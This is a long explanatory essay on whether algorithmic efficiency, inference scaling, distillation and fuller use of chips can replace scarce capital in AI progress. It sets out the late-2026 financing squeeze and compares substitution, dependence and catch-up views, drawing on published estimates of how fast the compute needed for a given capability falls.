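# Can algorithmic efficiency and inference scaling replace scarce capital in AI progress?

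## What capital buys in AI, and what might stand in for it

Most of the best-known artificial intelligence (AI) systems are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and can then answer questions, write software or work through a task on a computer. Making one takes an enormous amount of calculation on specialised chips in data centres, and developers must fund those chips well before the model earns anything. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI, credits the growth in computing since 2020 with driving AI progress and expects progress to slow if that growth slows.

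In the autumn of 2026 investors became warier of this spending. If money ran short, AI labs could still try training methods that need less computation, train existing models further, use more computation for each answer, train on a stronger model's outputs, or keep their chips busier. How much capital these methods could replace depends partly on whether the goal is to keep lowering the price of what AI can already do or to keep improving the best models.

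### From money to a model

In AI, compute means the amount of calculation used, counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. One H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ of them a second at its peak. A thousand H100s running for two months at 30% of that peak perform roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, the order of magnitude Epoch AI gives for training V3, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Capital is the money, from investors, lenders or retained profit, that pays for chips, data centres and long contracts for compute.

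A laboratory uses compute at several stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a large collection of text. The result is the base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the laboratory adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. Developers often group RL with other late training under the name post-training. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date.

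Laboratories pay for pretraining and RL before any customer uses the model. In principle, inference costs arise as customers use the model and pay for it, but contracts for computing capacity make a good part of the inference bill an advance payment too. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from cloud companies, as Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its accounts in October 2026 when it filed to go public. It links its recent results to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and it uses one pool of chips for training, research and serving customers. Some contracts oblige it to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon by April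 2036, whether or not it uses the chips. When demand exceeds the pool's capacity, Anthropic rents more at short notice and typically pays more per unit.

Few laboratories could cover such sums from their own cash. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Lenders fill the gap, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company that exists only to buy racks of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the racks if the payments stop. Broadcom, a chip company that benefits from the sale, promised to absorb part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt.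 Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion, which has no such promise and is repaid last, pays 8.5%. The lenders are relying on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn, so their confidence affects how many chips Anthropic can get.

### How a laboratory divides its compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and served around a billion users.

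In Anthropic's newer filing, the balance has moved the other way. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving customers took at most 27% of the total, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. The split was not entirely Anthropic's choice, since it reports that customers wanted more compute than it had.

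The training run that produces the released model accounts for a small share of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing ideas before a big run, and models that were never released. If OpenAI's ratio still held in 2025, final runs accounted for about a twentieth of its total compute spending.

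These estimates have wide margins. One video model accounts for around 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute, and without it the company's final-run share drops to about 12%. The figures are also in dollars rather than FLOP, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. Still, the pattern held at companies whose R&D compute budgets ranged from $141 million to $5 billion. The price of a final run, which is the number usually reported in the news, is therefore a poor guide to what a new model cost to develop. A follower that already knows which ideas work could in principle skip much of the experimenting. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this at the two Chinese companies, which trail the frontier, and found them at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai.

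### Four factors

Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with a formula that is worth turning round. In their version, the cost of a run is

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak capacity that does useful work, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The division gives the chip-hours that the run needs, and the hourly price turns those into money. Solving for FLOP instead shows how much calculation a budget buys: money, times calculation per dollar, times utilisation. One more factor is missing, because methods improve. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as models reaching the same capabilities with less computation, through better algorithms, data and training techniques. The software gain is the size of that improvement since some reference date. Multiplying it in gives effective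 compute:

**effective compute = money spent × calculation per dollar × utilisation × software gain**

Suppose a laboratory rents chips at $2 an hour, each with the peak speed that Denain and Wu use, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A dollar then buys about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak. With $10 million and a utilisation of 0.25, the laboratory gets about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its methods need half as much computation as those of the reference date, the software gain is 2 and the effective compute is about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the old methods, the same result would have cost $20 million. Because the factors multiply, doubling any of them has the same effect as doubling the budget.

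Because the equation is true by definition, it doesn't show whether one factor will keep growing when another stops. Money may well contribute to the software gain, since laboratories find better methods by running experiments, which use compute. Epoch AI expects slower compute growth to mean fewer or smaller experiments and to make discoveries harder. The equation also doesn't show how much capability a given amount of effective compute will produce.

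### Where the substitutes fit

Better training methods directly increase the software gain. Using installed chips more fully raises utilisation, and there seems to be room to do so. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining, which leaves about two-thirds of the chips' peak capacity unused even at the top of the range. Some of that capacity is hard to recover because memory and the links between chips limit utilisation.

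RL on existing models is harder to classify. It needs its own compute, which is expensive because much of RL consists of the model producing attempts, and this uses chips less fully than pretraining does. Denain and Wu put RL's utilisation at 0.05 to 0.20 in their main text and 0.01 to 0.10 in their appendix. But a laboratory that applies RL to a base model it already has avoids paying for a new pretraining run. If the result beats what the same spending on pretraining would have achieved, the difference belongs in the software gain. OpenAI did something close to this in 2025. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its earlier growth afterwards.

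Inference scaling means using more compute for each question to get a better answer. It is separate from the equation for training because it doesn't change the trained model. It still requires chips, but the cost comes with each question and a laboratory can pass it on to the customer, which makes inference scaling attractive when up-front money is short.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student reaches a given ability with much less compute than it would have needed alone. Whether this counts as a large software gain depends on whether one considers only the student developer's spending or also includes what was spent on the teacher.

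None of these candidates raises calculation per dollar, which depends on chip designs and rental prices. A shortage of capital could even raise it a little, because rents would fall if data-centre builders were left with spare capacity.

### A cheaper model or a better one

A method that halves the compute a model needs lets a laboratory build the same model for half the money or a better one for the same money. Only a laboratory already near the frontier can surpass the best existing model by taking the second option.

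Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, made AI cheaper to use but did not advance the frontier. It reached about 95% of the level of Anthropic's Fable 5 on widely used benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and cost 70% less to use, according to Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* (2026). Many customers would accept that trade-off, though 95% of a benchmark score need not mean 95% of the useful work. The frontier advanced in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, ahead of 164 for Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Despite its low price, K3 still depends on chips, as its long waiting list shows.

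### The money in late 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The four plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). These totals are much larger than what goes into frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

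Capital might become scarcer because AI spending has outgrown the profits that used to fund it. Google, Amazon and Meta all had negative cash flow in the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and Alphabet, Google's parent company, went from a surplus of $24.5 billion a year earlier to a deficit of $9.1 billion. Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Companies that need outside money depend on shareholders and lenders, who can refuse. Alphabet's shares fell 13% in one session after it reported its results. Between 6 October and 20 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9% and Nvidia fell 47.5%, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Borrowing also became more expensive as the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, according to Investing News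 Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), and investors began to doubt that returns would come fast enough to justify the debt. They were also worried about the American midterm elections, proposed tariffs and rising inflation, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

Falling share prices do not stop companies from ordering chips, and by the end of October the four big companies had barely changed their plans. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, citing late deliveries. Epoch AI argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, because lenders had already put up nearly $50 billion for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. That was before the selloff, and lenders have since become choosier.

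Investors have been wary mainly of the firms that build and rent out data centres. Over the three months to early December, the extra interest they demand on data-centre project bonds over safe benchmarks rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points, compared with 0.15 points for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* puts the yield on unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic, at around 17.5%. CoreWeave plans to avoid such borrowing through 2027, and expects to pay only 7–7.5% on a loan secured on Nvidia chips. Tighter financing would therefore reach a laboratory that owns few chips through its suppliers, and only after a delay, since much of the capacity it will use in 2027 is already under contract. If Anthropic wanted to cut capacity early, the easiest deal to leave would be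 the one with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia capacity, which it can exit on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

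## Three views on whether efficiency can replace capital

The substitution view is that if tighter financing left the leading AI laboratories with no more chips in 2028 than in 2027, their best models would keep improving because better software would get more out of the same chips. The dependence view is that software improvements would slow too, because finding them and benefiting from them both take growing amounts of compute. The catch-up view is that cheap models are weak evidence that the frontier can move without capital, because their low price reflects the cost of reproducing a capability that somebody else has already paid to discover.

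Most of the research behind these views deals with compute and mentions money only in passing. Chips improve, so a flat budget still buys more compute every year. Researchers mostly study a harsher case, in which growth in compute slows or stops.

### Substitution: better software on the same chips

The fullest case for substitution comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They ask whether AI could improve faster and faster on a constant amount of hardware. Software, for them, covers nearly everything apart from the chips: network designs, training algorithms, data, prompts, and the scaffolding of ordinary code that lets a model use tools or work alongside other copies of itself. Their argument starts from a future point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research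 that a remote employee could do. In outline it runs:

1. Software progress is already fast. Every year it cuts the compute needed for a given capability several times over.
2. A laboratory can spend that saving on a better model, by training a larger one on the same chips. Some software advances also add abilities that earlier models lacked altogether.
3. Training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. The chips that trained an automated researcher could therefore run a very large number of copies, and these would soon do much more research than people do now.
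4. Each doubling of the total research effort to date more than doubles what software can do on given hardware. Better software therefore adds researchers faster than new ideas become harder to find.
5. A fixed stock of chips would hold research back without stopping it, since better software also makes experiments and training runs cheaper.
6. So once AI can do all AI research, software progress could keep accelerating with no new chips.

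The argument depends mostly on the claim about doublings. Eth and Davidson express it as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, each doubling of software needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many automated researchers are available to do it, so it takes about 0.7 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, so it takes twice as long even with twice as many researchers. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The historical data behind their estimates mostly measure the compute needed to train a model, while the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson expect the two to fall at similar rates.

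They acknowledge that software improved while compute was growing quickly, and that the extra compute may have caused much of the improvement. They reply that experiments need less compute as software gets more efficient, and that researchers can often predict the result of a large run from small ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Research could also move towards prompting, scaffolding and short bouts of further training, which need fewer chips. Still, they concede that past researchers may have been finding the easy gains at each new scale of hardware, which would be impossible with a fixed stock of hardware. After allowing for this, they think r could be above or below 1.

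Training time is another obstacle, because a large run takes months no matter how many researchers a laboratory has. Eth and Davidson answer that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the total time for any number of runs never exceeds eight months. But efficiency used to shorten runs can't also improve models, so r has to stay above 1 after that share is subtracted.

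Eth and Davidson put the probability of such an acceleration between 30% and 60%, given constant hardware and full automation of AI research. They accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but they think this limit is probably far off, since a human learns to do research with much less computation than a frontier training run uses. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models how large the initial speed-up would be and how far software is from its limits.

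A shortage of capital could arrive before any of this applies. The first two premises suggest that human researchers, helped by today's AI, could keep improving models for a while after compute stopped growing, but Eth and Davidson don't defend that weaker claim. They do describe a milder outcome, in which r is too low for an acceleration but AI capacity still grows for about a year at roughly the mid-2020s pace with no new hardware. That year also begins only after AI has taken over all of the research.

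### Dependence: efficiency that needs growing compute

Some improvements to training save the same proportion of compute at any model size, while others, called scale-dependent innovations, save a larger proportion as models grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the efficiency gains they can account for between 2012 and 2023 to two scale-dependent changes. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which most current language models are based. The other was a better way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text.

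The yearly fall in compute requirements may therefore partly reflect larger training runs. A laboratory that adopted the transformer and then kept making its training runs bigger would have seen its compute saving over the LSTM grow every year without inventing anything else. Its software would seem to improve exponentially compared with the LSTM, though it might not be improving at all compared with a smaller transformer. This kind of software progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

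Finding the next big innovation might also become harder. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, and that some methods might do worse in small tests but better in large ones. In Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran its own small tests. It similarly found that developing and validating the largest advances had taken large amounts of compute. Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

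Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the need for experiments into a forecast. They use the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR: the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and A stands for the software gain. The growth of A depends on E, the compute that a laboratory spends on experiments. Over time the relationship settles down to

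**growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E**

Here λ is how strongly extra experiment compute speeds up discovery, and β is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If training and experiment compute grow together, the time horizon grows in proportion to them, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. If compute stays constant, A can still rise in the equations, but its percentage growth shrinks towards zero. When the model uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the harder milestones arrive years later than a simple extension of the trend would suggest.

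The philosopher Toby Ord makes a broader point about scaling. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he writes that every kind of compute scaling is quite inefficient on most standard measures, and that its steady gains come from exponentially increasing inputs, which can't go on forever. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that scaling had required very large investments from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. If those investments stopped growing, the gains from simply using more compute would shrink. This doesn't establish that software progress would slow as well. Someone could agree with Ord about scaling and still expect better algorithms to take over, so the dependence view needs the other researchers' work too. Taken together, the argument is:

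1. Steady gains from more compute need exponentially growing compute (Ord).
2. The largest past gains in efficiency grew with the amount of compute in use, and would have been much smaller without that growth (Gundlach and colleagues).
3. Finding new methods takes experiments, and experiments take compute. For the most important methods, the experiments may have to be large (Whitfill and colleagues, the Chicago team).
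4. So if a shortage of capital slows the growth of compute, the gains from scale, the savings from existing methods and the discovery of new ones would all slow together.

No single author defends this whole argument. Gundlach and colleagues say limits on compute "may" slow algorithmic progress substantially if the gains come mainly from scale-dependent innovations, a condition they infer by extrapolating from small models. They also leave out recent progress in RL and test no improvements in data. Better data is probably the best reason to doubt the second premise. In a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, whose benefits may depend less on scale. Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent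 methods do.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. They state that this assumption rules out a software-only acceleration, so their result isn't evidence against Eth and Davidson. An appendix sketches a version in which research labour also matters, with a weight α between 0 and 1. If the researchers are AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips, and savings in training carry over to running the model, their number rises in step with A. Progress then speeds up if α × λ ÷ β is greater than 1 and fades if it is less. Whitfill and colleagues set α to zero in their main model, while Eth and Davidson's basic calculation in effect sets it to one, which makes the condition r greater than 1. The two camps therefore disagree largely about how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

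In a financing squeeze, α might not matter much. Whitfill and colleagues find it plausible that labour and compute would slow down together, in which case their original result still holds. Eth and Davidson's case instead requires research labour to become abundant suddenly while the number of chips stays the same.

### Catch-up: what a cheap model costs and what a new one costs

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two things. Scher distinguishes them in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is how quickly better algorithms improve the best models, given some assumption about how compute grows.

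Researchers can measure catch-up using only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on how well older methods, such as those of 2012, would have performed with vastly more compute than anyone gave them at the time. Researchers usually estimate this by training a family of small models with the old methods and extrapolating. If a laboratory had actually trained such a large model in 2012, it would have set a record for later models to match with less compute, so the comparison would have measured catch-up instead.

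Catch-up could be faster than frontier progress for several reasons. A follower can train on data that a stronger model has generated. It also knows that the goal is reachable and may know some of the methods that worked. Scher confines his estimate to catch-up and draws no conclusion about whether cheap models can move the frontier. Putting his distinction together with points from Ho and from Denain and Wu gives a stronger argument:

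1. Once a model has reached a capability, others can reproduce it with rapidly falling amounts of compute (Scher).
2. Part of this fall comes from advantages that only followers have, above all the outputs of a stronger model (Scher).
3. Distillation makes a known level of capability cheaper to reach. It doesn't give a laboratory the capabilities that a larger training run would have produced (Ho).
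4. The usual compute figure for a follower's model leaves out the training of the teacher (Ho). It also leaves out the leader's experiments and unreleased models, which cost more than the final run (Denain and Wu).
5. So the low cost of a follower's model measures the cost of reproduction. It would be low even if the frontier stood still, and it doesn't show that the frontier can move without growing capital.

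The conclusion follows for a model whose savings come mostly from a teacher model. It is less certain for savings that a leading laboratory could also use, such as a better network design, because the leader can use them to build a better model. Scher also notes that if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms may be especially valuable there.

Leading laboratories can also distill their own models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI trained o3, one of its early reasoning models, partly on the outputs of its own larger GPT-4.5. If a laboratory could use one very large model to make better and cheaper ones, distillation would help move the frontier, though someone would still have to pay for the large model. Ho, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, adds that distillation can't explain all of the catching up by Chinese laboratories.

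The catch-up view is compatible with either of the other two. Someone could believe both that DeepSeek's prices prove little about discovery and that automated researchers will one day improve the frontier on fixed hardware. The substitution and dependence views contradict each other about the frontier, though the truth could lie between them.

### Where the views part

Six questions separate them:

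1. How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall? A slow fall would weaken the substitution view before the argument about automation even begins, since Eth and Davidson's r depends on the measured rate. A fast fall wouldn't settle the matter, because it might describe followers better than leaders, or depend on which old method serves as the baseline.

2. Does software progress need growing compute? This is where Eth and Davidson disagree with Whitfill and colleagues. The answer depends on how far research labour can replace large experiments, and on whether improvements in data grow with scale as the gain from the transformer did.

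3. How far do RL and inference scaling go? Each can improve a model without a new pretraining run, so both look attractive to a laboratory short of money. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, treats them as two separate kinds of scaling. If both need exponentially growing compute, they put off the need for capital without removing it.

4. What does distillation need? If a student can't pass its teacher, a world in which nobody pays for stronger teachers will soon have little left to copy. If further training can take the student past the teacher, the catch-up view loses much of its force.

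5. How much slack do installed chips hold? A chip can't do more than its peak, so better utilisation is a gain that a laboratory can make only once. It could still matter a good deal if capital were scarce for just a year or two.

6. What does DeepSeek show? Its low-cost V3 and R1 models can serve as evidence for each view, depending on how much of the saving came from new methods, how much from stronger models, and how many chips the company needed to find out what worked. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that computing power is its biggest constraint, and that the main gap with the United States is in access to resources rather than technical know-how, according to Reuters, citing the Chinese state-owned outlet Yicai. After years of refusing outside capital, DeepSeek recently completed its first fundraising round, and it plans to build large computing clusters of its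 own.

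## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Two estimates of how fast the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls were published in December 2025. One was about sixfold a year, and the other was sixteenfold to sixtyfold. Until then, the figure researchers quoted most was about threefold. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers looked at different models, measured capability differently and fitted the trend in different ways.

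### Following the cheapest model

The simpler method measures catch-up progress. The researcher picks a test score, finds the first model that reached it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. On a chart of compute over time where each step up is a tenfold increase, these models lie roughly along a straight line, and its slope gives the yearly fall in compute.

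Hernandez and Brown used a version of this approach for image recognition in 2020. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports their finding that matching AlexNet, a 2012 model, had come to need 44 times less compute. The estimated software gain depends heavily on the score chosen as the target. It looks small for an easy score, because old methods soon reach it with bigger budgets alone. For a hard score, old methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so nearly all the improvement looks like software.

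Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applies the method to about 80 language models from 2023 to 2025, using compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher drew a separate line for every five points on the index. The compute needed fell about twofold a year on one line and about 30,000-fold on another. The median was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented lines was 57-fold. After taking earlier research into account, Scher settled on 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

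For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the compute to train and was more capable. At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability would fall roughly fortyfold in a year.

### Fitting a statistical model

The other method uses all the models for which there is data, instead of only the record-holders. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Their measure of ability was how accurately a model predicts the next word in standard collections of text. A model's error shrinks as the model gets bigger and as it trains on more text, so they wrote, in simplified form:

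**error = A ÷ (effective model size)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β**

Effective model size and effective data are the real amounts multiplied by factors that each grow at a constant yearly rate. The estimate uses the growth rates and constants that best match the models' actual errors. Because training compute is roughly six times model size times data, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months (95% interval of about 5 to 14 months), a nearly threefold reduction each year.

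Next-word prediction says little about whether a model can fix software or solve a physics problem, and the benchmarks that do test such things soon become too easy to separate new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the gap between them predicts the model's score. The original GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

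**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

where ln is the natural logarithm, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a family of models trained in the same way at different sizes, so that compute is the main difference between them. The slope of capability against compute is k. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, gave an average of 0.168.
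2. Using that k, work out b for the models that were at the frontier when they came out, and measure how fast it rises. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

Small changes in k greatly change the estimated yearly fall in compute. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold fall, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold fall. Including statistical uncertainty, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1-fold to 50-fold. They also estimated k from every model with a known compute figure, which gave a fall of about threefold. Tracking the models that used the least compute, as Scher did, gave falls from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of tenfold.

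### The estimates, in dollars

Ho, the lead researcher on both statistical papers, reviewed the evidence in a February 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI. Ho's personal best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year. Unlike the other figures, this one is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. Ho says the guess might change from one day to the next. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on software progress included no newer estimate of the overall rate.

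| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | About 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, with later data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, recent frontier models | Statistical model | About 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Cheapest model | 16–60×; 20× overall view | 2–200× (80%) |
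| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute | Judgement | About 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on compute for one training run. At constant chip prices, reaching the same capability two years later would cost about $11 million if the compute needed falls threefold a year, $2.8 million if it falls sixfold and $1 million if it falls tenfold. The ends of Ho's interval give $25 million and $40,000. If calculation per dollar also rises 30% a year, as Epoch AI reports, each cost would be about 40% lower. These figures exclude the experiments before the final run.

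Comparisons of actual training costs are harder to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open project. Seven years later, nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes roughly sixfold of that reduction to cheaper hardware. The remaining hundredfold works out to a little under twofold a year, at the bottom of the published estimates. However, GPT-2 is a very easy target by 2026 standards, and easy targets tend to make software gains look small.

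### Reasons to doubt the numbers

All of these estimates rest on few models. Twelve Llama models determine k in the 2025 paper, and between three and eight record-holders set the trend on most of Scher's lines. The lowest-compute method is also unusually sensitive to errors, because an underestimate of a model's compute enters the trend, while an overestimate usually drops out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a 200-fold fall because of a couple of bad entries. Close release dates can also distort the trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that difference would be a fall of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

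One critic of Scher's post thought the high figure came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted this and continued to consider the method unreliable, but still forecast a fall of about thirteenfold over the following year on Scher's own measure, so the two disagreed less about the rate than their exchange suggests.

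Many developers keep their training compute secret, which leaves fewer data points and can distort the trend. Scher had no good figure for OpenAI's o1 and left it out, which made Grok 3 the first model in its capability band. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, as Scher thinks plausible, the trend line should start lower and fall more slowly.

Developers may also train models for the tests. Later models have had more opportunity to do this, which would exaggerate the gains. In 2025, Ho and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing models' scores on benchmarks that major laboratories report with their scores on benchmarks the laboratories don't report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and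 can't show whether high scores on either group carry over to useful work.

The most serious objection is that the equation in the 2024 paper treats all laboratories as having equally good methods on any given date. As Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, that would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI. This can bias the estimate because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly according to how good their methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit will credit the data with some of what the methods did and underestimate software progress. But a laboratory with much better methods might not bother with a huge dataset, since it can win without one, and the fit would then underestimate the value of data and overestimate software progress.

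Some evidence points to the second possibility. The 2024 paper estimates β in the equation, which describes how much extra data helps, at around 0.04, while experiments that kept the methods fixed found about 0.37. Since the estimated rate of progress is proportional to 1 ÷ β, a first pass suggests that the 2024 paper overstated the rate by a factor of about nine. Dividing the exponential growth rate behind the 3× figure by nine would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years. Compute needs would then fall by about 11% a year, and the $100 million run would still cost about $79 million two years later.

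Whitfill doesn't claim that this is the true rate. The calculation ignores model size, and the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also simulated the problem with true progress set at 45% a year. The fit returned 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether good methods went with large or small datasets, although these figures depend on how much laboratories differ in the simulation. Ho accepts the criticism and calls it potentially devastating for the 2024 paper. The 2025 paper partly avoids the problem by estimating k within families of models that share the same methods, but it relies on those twelve Llama models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker later still estimated about threefold a year, with a range of 2 to 40.

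Post-training is the other large gap. The 2024 paper deliberately excludes it. The newer estimates use benchmark scores, which reflect post-training, but compare them with compute figures that mostly leave it out, so recent models appear to have needed less compute than they did. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in the sample, so the error should be small for that period, but Grok 4 used a lot and other laboratories have since moved in the same direction. The estimates also omit the compute that reasoning models use to work through a problem at length before answering. Scher replies that the cost of completing one task is usually small. That is a fair answer to the worry that someone could misuse a model once, but it is less convincing for a business that pays for millions of tasks.

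Ho still thinks the compute needed for a given capability most likely falls severalfold a year. Different methods give similar estimates, and computer vision shows similar rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold efficiency gain a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year.

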